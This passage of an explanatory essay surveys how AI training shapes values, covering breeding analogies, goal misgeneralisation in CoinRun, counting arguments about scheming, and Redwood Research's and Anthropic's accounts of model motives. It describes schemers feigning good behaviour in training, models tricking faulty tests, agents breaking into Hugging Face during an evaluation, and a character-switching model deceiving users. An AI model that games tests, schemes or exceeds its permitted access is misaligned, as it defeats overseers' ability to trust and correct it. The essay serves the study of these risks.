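Other critics dispute the biology, pointing out that animals do pass on some of what they learn. Young animals copy their parents, some parents teach, and beavers leave dams behind for their offspring. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same, which suggests considerable machinery for imitation. If animals already had ways to pass on learning, gaining that ability cannot be what set off the human takeoff.

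Alternatively, culture may have crossed a threshold. Let R be the average number of people who learn an idea from each person who holds it. After 50 rounds of copying, the number of people holding an idea falls to about 0.5% of its starting value if R = 0.9 and grows about 117-fold if R = 1.1. A small improvement in copying could therefore have a sudden, enormous effect, and nobody knows whether AI development has a similar threshold ahead of it. Pope's defenders can reply that imitation passes on far less than speech and that animals rarely build on what they inherit. That seems right, and a milder version of his claim still holds, that very little learning accumulated before humans. But the history is too uncertain for him to dismiss a threshold as confidently as he does.

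### Learning within one lifetime

If gradient descent resembles a brain's learning more than it resembles evolution, human development is the natural place to look for evidence. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, and Pope argued for doing so in 2022. People are the only generally intelligent minds available for study, and each person acquires values by learning. The genome can't list the particular people and causes that somebody will come to love, yet most people end up caring about things in the world and not just about pleasant sensations. Turner and Pope think researchers should find out how this happens before concluding that it is nearly impossible to make it happen in a machine.

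Human learning resembles AI training fairly closely. A brain learns partly by predicting what it will sense next and partly from reward, much as a language model goes through pretraining and then reinforcement learning. Learning also changes the brain's connections directly, rather than through a genome. Even so, Pope says in a footnote that he doesn't find human learning all that informative, only far more so than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

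Belrose argues that upbringing works well on brains nobody can edit. Byrnes answers that parents get credit for what innate social drives do. His answer changes who counts as the trainer, because on this view the genome supplies the reward function and parents supply some of the experience it acts on.

A chimpanzee raised in a human home gets much of a human child's experience and still becomes a chimpanzee. The home greatly affects how a child turns out, but only because the child has drives that respond to it. A language model lacks these drives, although it is trained on an enormous amount of writing by people who had them. Nobody yet knows how well the writing substitutes for the drives, and studying human development cannot settle the question, because no human has ever learned from writing alone.

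The innate reward system is also far from ideal. Bullying and getting away with a lie can both feel good, so parents sometimes have to work against what a child's brain reinforces. Developers can choose the reward themselves. This gives them an advantage over parents if they know what to reward, but they can do worse if they leave out something that evolution supplied.

### Selective breeding and the case of dogs

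*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a 2026 essay, compares AI developers, who choose the text a model reads and the rewards it gets, to breeders, who decide where animals live and which of them reproduce. The essay therefore calls it misleading to judge dogs by how well they pursue reproductive success in general. People selected them for good behaviour in the places where they actually lived, and by that standard breeding did well. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong release of the hormone oxytocin in response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

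According to the essay, gradient descent should do even better. The dog genome cannot encode an idea as complex as what people want from a companion, whereas a language model can explain that idea in detail. The author accepts that a model may understand what its developers want without adopting it, but argues that post-training can connect such ideas to the model's behaviour.

Breeding has hidden costs, however. Breeders who care only about looks may pass on fearfulness and reactivity, as The Common Reader's *Breeding Tells* reports. A dog can inherit these traits without ever becoming aggressive, but a bad early experience can bring out the aggression. Geneticists have a simple formula for such side effects:

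change in the unselected trait = r × change in the selected trait

When breeders select for one trait, a genetically correlated trait changes by r times as much, where r is the genetic correlation and each change is measured in that trait's own genetic standard deviations. If a prized coat has a correlation of 0.3 with fearfulness, breeding that moves the coat by two units also moves fearfulness by 0.6, even if nobody has looked at it. Something similar happens in a neural network because different behaviours share weights. A small training step that lowers the loss L changes another measured behaviour, B, by about −η∇L·∇B, where η is the learning rate. This change is zero only when the two gradients happen to be perpendicular, so developers cannot confine the effects of training to the behaviour they choose to reward.

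Even a well-bred dog might not be safe with much more power. In the breeding essay, the author imagines a superintelligent dog that replaces humans with superhumanly good owners, who love and play with their dogs more than any person could. It might ignore humanity, alter it by force or kill it while building a paradise for dogs. The author adds that people breeding dogs to that level of intelligence would have time to keep correcting their aims along the way. The analogy gives no evidence about whether AI developers will have that time. A capable model could also behave well just to be selected, which dogs cannot do because they don't know that anyone is selecting them.

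Another objection is that breeders start from an animal they already know. A dog breeder can change the animal's traits, but each generation is still recognisably a dog, with a dog's needs and limits. Developers have no such assurance when they start from a network with random weights. This is a good objection to comparing pretraining with breeding. Post-training is closer to breeding, since it starts from a model that has absorbed a great range of human characters, and developers can run and examine that model first. They also have much finer tools than a breeder. Nobody could breed a dog to speak English, but developers can give a model billions of examples of the behaviour they want.

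### A model that combines selection and learning

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) puts selection and learning into one mathematical model. Many copies of an agent face the same situation, and each copy either completes its task or obeys a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m new copies, and the rest produce none.

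Suppose the environment rewards the task with probability p, and a share f of the copies chooses the task. The population's long-run growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f = p. With p = 0.8, a copy that always does the task earns a reward 80 percent of the time. If every copy does so, the whole population disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. A population that splits 80 to 20 survives, although each copy earns a reward only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

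In practice an agent doesn't know p and has to learn it. After n encounters with a situation, k of which rewarded the task, the learning agent in the model does the task with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β describe its leanings before any experience. With enough experience this approaches p in every situation. It approaches zero where people never reward the task, so the agent learns firm rules as well as compromises. When the rewards come from people, Brennan and colleagues call the process socialisation. They compare it with an agent that gives the task and the rule fixed weights. If the task has any weight at all, that agent becomes almost certain to break the rule once the task is valuable enough, even where people would never approve.

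A population's average behaviour can follow the learning formula exactly even if no individual learns. This happens when members start with a suitable spread of fixed tendencies and selection changes how common each tendency is. In this model, at least, the average depends on the pattern of rewards, not on whether selection or learning produced it. This supports the breeding essay's emphasis on who chooses the rewards.

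Socialisation can wear off when an agent's environment stops rewarding it. Suppose people have rewarded the rule n_H times in some situation and never the task, and the agent then moves to a test environment that rewards only the task. If the agent started with no preference, it takes n_H further encounters before at least half its copies choose the task. But if an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter, a violation of the rule becomes more likely than not after only about √(2n_H ln 2) encounters, which is 12 when n_H = 100 and 37 when n_H = 1,000. If the agent instead forgets older results, so that each encounter moves its behaviour a tenth of the way toward the latest result, seven encounters are enough to reverse its disposition, however long people had trained it.

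These results carry over to some kinds of training better than others. For a choice between two actions, the growth rate is the negative of the supervised fine-tuning loss, apart from the constant log m. A model that imitates a mixed set of human choices will therefore also tend toward f = p. When p = 0.8, reinforcement learning that only maximises average reward instead pushes the model toward always doing the task. The average reward is pf + (1 − p)(1 − f), and its slope in f is 2p − 1, which is 0.6 whatever f is. Brennan and colleagues likewise find that always doing the task is best when each copy's reward varies independently of the others'.

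Brennan and colleagues open with an incident from summer 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation measured success only by whether agents captured a "flag" from a target program. In the researchers' model, selection on such a measure favours agents that always pursue the task. But they say that the incident does not show how the agents acquired their behaviour, and that their own experiments with small networks do not show that deployed language models work this way. They also stress that what people reward may differ from what they ought to value. If raters rewarded flattery 30 percent of the time, a perfectly socialised model would flatter 30 percent of the time.

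### What one precedent can prove

Human evolution shows that a search for reproductive success can produce minds that want other things, and dogs show that people can shape an animal that mostly treats them well. Each example is enough to refute a claim that its outcome is impossible, but neither shows how often a search would produce that outcome.

One case is weak evidence of how often searches go wrong. Suppose that, before any observation, the share r of searches that go wrong is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After one observed failure, the probability that r is below some value x is x². There is then a 95 percent chance that r lies between about 16 and 99 percent, a range that covers nearly everything people in this debate believe. The calculation also assumes that human evolution was a random draw from the same set of processes as AI training, which Pope denies.

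Billions of human lifetimes might seem to solve the problem, but they are not independent cases, because people share nearly the same innate drives. If n cases all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases, and this never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.1, eight billion people are worth about ten independent minds. They show how one reward system behaves across many upbringings, and much less about what a different reward system would produce. Dog breeds have the same limitation, since they all descend from wolves. AI developers are better placed to measure a rate, because they can train many models, change one thing at a time and count the results.

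## What training data leave open and what decides the rest

A model with only two weights can show how much training data leave open. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its training data consist of one example, x = (1, 1), with a target of 1. The loss is

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training example perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (−7, 8). Which pair gradient descent reaches depends on the starting weights, because each step changes both weights by the same amount, as in the example of real and apparent help. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (0.6, −0.2), it reaches (0.9, 0.1). Both finished models give the same output on the training example, but on a new input, (1, 0), the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.9.

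The result also depends on any penalty on the weights and on the scale of the inputs. A small penalty on large weights, such as 0.01(w₁² + w₂²), gradually removes the difference between the two weights, so both starting points lead to about (0.498, 0.498). If the second feature is twice as large, the example becomes (1, 2), and gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.2, 0.4). The second feature then supplies 0.8 of the output and the first only 0.2, just because the second is larger.

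Inductive bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Forecasting a model's values therefore requires knowing both which values would fit the training data and something about the bias that makes some of them more likely.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to demonstrate this problem experimentally in a trained agent's goals. It used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward.

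The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. The reward was correct throughout, so CoinRun is better evidence of inner misalignment than ChatGPT's flattery, where OpenAI had put user approval into the reward.

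Success rates can hide the failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13 percent of the time. A baseline agent, included to show how often an agent would run into the coin in passing, got it 55.50 percent of the time. The trained agent's success rate therefore doesn't show that it had partly learned the intended goal, because it may have gained the other 3.63 percentage points by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

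Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agent was pursuing instead. Their training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor's goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies, even though both were trained on the same reward.

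When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent went for it far more often, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

The two-weight model helps explain how so few examples can have such a large effect. Let a share ε of its training examples be (1, 0) with a target of 1, so that the first feature appears without the second. The loss becomes

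L = (1 − ε)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ε(w₁ − 1)²

For any ε between 0 and 1, the only perfect fit is now (1, 0). But with ε = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.1, the sum of the weights gets within 1 percent of its target in about ten steps, while the error in how credit is divided between them halves only about every 350 steps. A few informative examples can correct that division if training continues long enough.

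The easy remedy for CoinRun doesn't work everywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner and then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In both games, the researchers also knew in advance which two goals they needed to separate.

### Counting the goals that fit

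If many goals fit the training data, one way to estimate the odds of getting the right one is to count them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern: when possible Xs far outnumber possible Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, the outcome will probably be an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so training will probably not produce one of them.

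The best-known critique is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). It disputes an argument about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had argued that a model with honest motives needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn the same reward with almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now helps with all of them. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith himself puts more trust in a looser version, only that the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there are so many ways to get one.

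Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks only memorise. They take the example of a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. The network trains on 992 problems, and the number of functions that get all 992 right is about

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

A function picked at random from these would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 tries. By the counting argument, the network should be useless on new problems, but in the experiment Belrose and Pope cite, networks generalised to problems outside the training set.

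A network can fit its training data and still fail on other data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues made such networks deliberately by adding a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on other data. These networks scored almost perfectly in training but got less than 53 percent on a test where guessing gets 50. Networks trained the ordinary way on the same task got 98.5 percent. The bad networks tended to be close to the good ones in the space of possible weights, so gradient descent had passed near many bad solutions and ended at a good one.

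Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. Its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. A die has six faces but also a continuous range of orientations, and if all orientations were equally likely, it would often come to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope reject the principle altogether and put the chance of schemers arising by themselves at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

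Belrose and Pope are right that nobody can get a probability by counting functions as though each were equally likely. But success at addition does not show that training finds the intended goal, because the test problems were the same kind as the training problems. The CoinRun agent would also do well on new levels with the coin at the right-hand end, even though it had not learned to pursue the coin. Belrose and Pope cite research by John Miller and colleagues showing that test performance is usually predictable from training performance, even when the test data look fairly different. That is reassuring about many changes of circumstance, but it may not apply to a change that separates two goals that had always coincided in training.

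Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has goals apart from its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection could not determine whether a frog aims at flies or at little black dots, since either aim catches the same flies. They answer that selection only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the frog is likely to meet. That answer works only as long as those situations don't change. In a pond covered with small black seeds, a frog that snapped at dots would go hungry, so it would matter a great deal whether the frog aimed at dots or flies.

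### Weighting the count

Several commenters on the essay replied that a sensible counting argument weights each goal by how readily training would reach it, rather than treating all goals as equally likely. One pointed out that counting settings of a network's parameters instead of functions already gives simple functions more weight, because a simple function leaves more of the parameters free.

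A machine with ten on-off switches shows why. If a behaviour depends on only three of the switches, the other seven can be in any position, so it occurs in 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 settings. A behaviour that needs all ten switches in particular positions occurs in one. Every extra switch that a behaviour requires halves its share. If a goal takes k bits to specify, this suggests giving it a weight of

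2⁻ᵏ

If the intended goal is 20 bits long and each unintended goal that also fits the data is 30 bits long, each unintended goal gets 1/1,024 of the intended goal's weight. The intended goal then has a 67 percent chance if there are 500 unintended goals, but a 17 percent chance if there are 5,000. The weighted argument avoids the memorisation objection, but its conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has measured for a real model.

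Another commenter asked what counting the possible solutions adds once each is weighted by its probability. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its exact bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is within about 0.03 of 0.6. This commenter also cited CoinRun against the pessimists. When a few coins were randomly placed in training, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though an astronomical number of strange policies would also have fit the data. A defender of the counting argument answered that under any reasonable weighting he could think of, the solutions that generalise badly still vastly outweigh those that generalise as he would want. He didn't give a calculation, and the critic wondered why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out many of deep learning's successes, such as assistants that follow instructions in languages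 absent from their instruction training.

The defenders' best answer is that a CoinRun agent can't plan to collect coins now in order to do something else later. A model that could plan this way might give good answers in pursuit of almost any long-term goal, so extra training examples would not narrow down its goal as they did in CoinRun. One commenter conceded that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. CoinRun's encouraging result therefore applies to models that don't scheme, and it can't show whether more capable models will scheme.

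Gradient descent clearly favours some kind of simplicity, but which kind is much less clear. Some theorists measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Belrose, who has researched the question, would be shocked if that were the right measure for neural networks. Belrose and Pope point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could get away with something, so they count this tendency as evidence against scheming. They also argue that a deep network works like a collection of shallower ones, which are bad at long chains of if-then reasoning.

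Both points are some evidence against a tendency to scheme arising without being trained in, but the behaviour of today's assistants weakens that evidence. Changing one word of a request can turn a helpful answer into a refusal, and a model that writes out its reasoning can follow a chain with many more steps than its network has layers. Training can evidently overcome both biases where doing so improves performance in training.

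People may also find it hard to guess what is simple for a network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Nothing in the training data made colour more important than shape, and people describing the task could easily have expected the agent to choose the red line.

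### Motives that survive selection

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model tries to predict motives from what training rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an organisation that studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, summarises the model and develops one part of it. A motive, in this account, is a pattern in a model's computation that steers its choices. The theory places the consequences of those choices on a causal graph, which in simplified form is

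choices → results that look good → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

Training strengthens the patterns that produced highly rewarded choices, and those patterns then influence the released model. Motives differ in which step in this sequence they aim at. A reward-seeker's goal is reward itself. Redwood Research places it in a larger family, fitness-seekers, whose goals are reward, influence in deployment or something very close to them. Schemers, the second family, have a goal that comes later, such as power in ten years' time, and seek reward because it helps them persist through training. The third family, which Redwood Research calls kludges, are mixtures of drives aimed at earlier steps, such as pleasing users and making software tests pass.

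When a coding task has a faulty test, the quickest way to get full marks is to write code that tricks the test. A reward-seeker does this for the marks, a schemer does it to avoid being trained into something else, and a model with a mixture of drives does it because making tests pass has become a habit. All three write the same code and get the same reward, so training strengthens their motives equally.

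The ideal formula for reinforcement learning, which Shapira and colleagues used for flattery, makes this precise if one applies it to motives instead of answers. Let two motives earn average rewards r₁ and r₂, and let β again measure how hard training pushes. Then

odds after training = odds before training × exp(β(r₁ − r₂))

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so no amount of training changes the odds. An honest model that refused to trick faulty tests might earn 0.98 where a reward-seeker earned 1. Training would multiply the odds in favour of the reward-seeker by about 2.7 at β = 50 and about 55 at β = 200. On this account, good values are at risk mainly where bad behaviour scores better, and developers can try to reduce that difference in score.

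When several motives earn equal reward, which one training produces depends on inductive bias, which Redwood Research calls implicit priors. Reward-seekers and schemers are both simple in the sense that one goal covers every situation, so training may reinforce that goal more often than a narrow habit. But a schemer also needs reasoning that makes it seek reward only while doing so serves its real goal, and it never needs that condition during training. If the unused reasoning fades, the model becomes a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research offers this as a reason to expect fewer schemers, not as proof, and also considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

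Even "wants reward" leaves some things open. In reinforcement learning, the total that strengthens an action taken at time t is usually its return,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ sets how much later rewards count. Language models often get a single reward at the end of a task, and every action then has the same return, provided γ = 1. A model that wants the highest reward for the whole task behaves exactly like one in which each action serves only its own return. The second might be safer, since no single action could accomplish a takeover, but this kind of training gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

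The model does predict differences outside training. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own reward inside a sealed environment. A pure reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then remove its reward-seeking. An AI that wanted to influence deployment would decline so as not to be replaced. Developers who kept training until no model accepted could therefore end up with an AI that wanted to influence deployment, or with a reward-seeker that had stopped believing them.

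Redwood Research leaves large parts of the forecast open. Real models will probably have mixed motives, and a small desire for long-term power might matter whenever acting on it would reduce reward only slightly. Motives could also change as a model reflects on them or shares notes with other copies of itself. Nobody knows how close training brings a model to the behaviour that would earn the most reward, and the whole forecast starts from that question.

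### Characters learned in pretraining

In Anthropic's persona selection model, published in February 2026, post-training refines the Assistant, one of the characters learned in pretraining. On this account, one can predict that training on an answer to a prompt will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

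In an invented example, the Assistant has a 95 percent probability of being conscientious before training, a 4 percent probability of being careless and a 1 percent probability of being malicious. When asked for ordinary code, the conscientious character would include a particular security hole 0.1 percent of the time, the careless one 5 percent and the malicious one 50 percent. After training on one example with the security hole, the probabilities of the three characters become about 12, 25 and 63 percent. After two, the probability of the malicious character is about 96 percent. Anthropic uses this kind of shift to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour.

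If careless programmers left the hole as often as malicious ones did, the careless character would be about four times as probable as the malicious one, and the same theory would predict a sloppy assistant with no ill will. The theory makes a prediction that could fail only if someone sets these probabilities before seeing the result. Anthropic's account is more persuasive where the connection is hard to reverse, as when a model trained to use archaic bird names later said that the United States has 38 states.

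If a user explicitly asks for insecure code, a conscientious assistant may well supply it, so a training example that includes the request is no longer evidence of malice. Anthropic says that training with such requests, a technique called inoculation prompting, prevents the broader misbehaviour. It compares this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The model's outputs can be identical with and without the request, so here too the behaviour alone doesn't determine what training teaches.

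Other evidence comes from models' internal features. Anthropic cites work on GPT-4o that found a feature controlling much of the model's emergent misalignment. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found that less than 1 percent of the features it examined were new to the post-trained model. Anthropic warns that researchers may find features from pretraining easier to interpret, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

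Pretraining data also contain many stories about dangerous AI. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Anthropic finds it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. It therefore recommends adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, and cites a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of benign AI to pretraining led to more benign assistants.

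Anthropic gives a reason to expect training to reuse these characters. They already have goals, beliefs and ways of acting, so adjusting one fits post-training data more easily than building a new agent from nothing. Anthropic compares this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. Its shorter article, *Persona selection model*, says that the company would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

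The biggest question Anthropic leaves open is whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. The network might be a neutral simulator, with every goal belonging to a character, or it might have alien goals of its own and play the Assistant only while that serves them. An intermediate possibility is that training builds a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Anthropic imagines a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case the system deceives the user although neither character is dishonest, so studying the Assistant's motives would not reveal the deception.

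In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed preferences even when writing the user's words. Researchers gave it an unfinished user message that was about to report a coin flip, where heads meant a task the model favours and tails meant one it avoids. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many variants, the pretrained version gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had evidently changed more than the Assistant's replies, but Anthropic thinks each of the competing views can explain this.

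### Where the two accounts disagree

The accounts differ on which bad values to expect. Anthropic expects dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, in forms researchers can look for using examples from human writing. The behavioral selection model allows for motives that no person in the training data had, such as an overriding concern with whatever number a training program is about to record. Stories and well-chosen examples should do a lot to improve a model's values if Anthropic is right, but they won't help much if selection dominates and cheating still gets more reward.

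Cheating on faulty tests could help distinguish the two accounts. On Anthropic's view, rewarding a model for cheating should make the Assistant more like a person who cheats, so some dishonesty should appear in unrelated conversations where it earns no reward. A reward-seeker would have no reason to be dishonest in those conversations, and a narrow habit of tricking tests would not appear in them. This test is imperfect because a reward-seeker might not know when it is in training, but it is more useful than checking whether the model cheats on the next coding task. Both accounts support inoculation prompting. Anthropic's reason is that it stops cheating from being evidence of bad character, while Redwood Research says it can let a model with good intentions earn close to the highest reward.

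The odds formula suggests that Anthropic's account and Mallen and Shlegeris's may describe two parts of one process. Pretraining largely sets the initial odds, and post-training multiplies them by a factor that depends on reward. If the Assistant starts out 10,000 times as likely as a reward-seeker, and cheating earns an extra 0.02 of reward, β has to reach about 460 before the two are equally likely. If cheating earns an extra 0.2, β only has to reach about 46. Longer reinforcement learning on tasks that are easy to exploit would therefore move a model from the situation Anthropic describes toward the one Mallen and Shlegeris describe. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, proposes something similar without the formula. It suggests that weak reinforcement learning may look like selection among characters, while that description fails completely for strong reinforcement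 learning. It also asks where the change happens and how anyone could measure it.

The formula can't represent a motive that was absent at the start, but reinforcement learning can create new abilities. Networks that began with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games. The evidence about language models is mixed. Anthropic cites one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. It expects much larger post-training runs to give models more opportunities to develop goals that don't belong to any character. Still, its impression is that its theory predicted assistants' behaviour at least as well after post-training grew during 2025.

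## What training experiments show about how predictable values are

Researchers can test claims about inductive bias by training a model many times and changing one thing at a time. This can show whether the same training setup always produces the same values, whether a model takes on the values in its data, and whether training on one behaviour changes others. Repeated training is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than commercial ones.

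### Repeating the same recipe

In every training run, new weights start as random numbers, the examples come in a random order, and in reinforcement learning the model tries answers partly at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. If runs that differ only in their seed end up with different values, nobody could have forecast those values from the data and the method alone.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the role of chance in pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. At 4,662 places in ordinary text, they compared the probabilities that different runs gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

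KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log[p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) and q(w) are the two runs' probabilities for token w. It is zero when the runs agree completely. If one run gives two candidate words 90 and 10 percent and the other gives them 60 and 40 percent, the divergence is about 0.23.

Between about steps 16 and 256, the runs converged quickly as they all learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had begun. The loss fell throughout, so models can all get better at predicting text while becoming less like one another.

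The runs agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they ended further apart than they started. Agreement improved with model size, which is encouraging for forecasting a large model's behaviour. But 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and Fehlauer and colleagues measured word predictions, not choices.

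For post-training, the best evidence on seeds comes from Liu and colleagues, whose models learned survey answers from two groups in varying proportions. They scored each model by

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ count the answers that match the majority view of each group. A score of 0.5 means that the model favours neither. For Democrats and Republicans, they repeated every training sequence with three seeds. The table gives the typical standard deviation of the score between seeds.

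| Training sequence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Supervised, then preference training | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Supervised, preference, then reinforcement learning | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Supervised, reinforcement learning, then preference | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

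These differences are small compared with the effect of the data. Changing the training answers from all Republican to all Democratic moved the Llama model's score from 0.00 to 0.99. But the amount of random variation a method produced depended on the model. Reinforcement learning followed by preference training gave the least variation of any sequence in Qwen and the most in OLMo. Three seeds could also easily miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten turned out badly, there would be a 73 percent chance of seeing no bad runs among three.

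A result can hold across seeds and still be wrongly described as a change in values. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of training usually reversed as well, so that more Democratic training data made a model look more Republican. The models had partly learned which option number to pick. The options often ran in order from one end of an opinion scale to the other, so the number was correlated with the opinion during training, much as the right-hand wall was with the coin in CoinRun.

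Two models can also give the same answers but differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training. They told the models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the Republican majority's answer. Models that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39 percent of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats, compared with 14 percent for models that had leaned Democratic after both stages. Scaling down the weight changes from the second stage flipped 59 percent of the answers in models that had started out Republican, but 1 percent in models that had been Democratic throughout. A developer therefore needs to know a model's training history as well as its current answers to predict how it will respond to pressure.

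In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether 32 cognitive biases in language models come from chance, fine-tuning data or pretraining. One such bias is preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and to the same question with a biasing element added. These biases are systematic tendencies in choice, though not values in the usual sense.

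Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three random seeds each. Bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on a test of general knowledge did. The averages over seeds correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions, so they accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the variation across biases. Chance explains only part of this gap, because the researchers used a training method that needed fewer computing resources than the developers' and, for T5, a much smaller sample of the original data.

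They then swapped the fine-tuning datasets, so that each base model also learned from the other's examples. To see which models resembled each other, they calculated a silhouette score. For each model this is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the models in its own group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are clearly separate. Grouping the models by their pretraining gave an average of 0.104, grouping them by their fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014.

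Pretraining therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12 percent further apart than models that shared it. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers those differences as well as the training text. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to OLMo and T5.

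### Whether models take on the values in their data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured models' opinions throughout post-training, not only at the end. They used two Llama models and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. At each checkpoint a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic. The researchers treated the average probabilities of the three stances as the model's value on that topic. In a check of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92 percent of the time.

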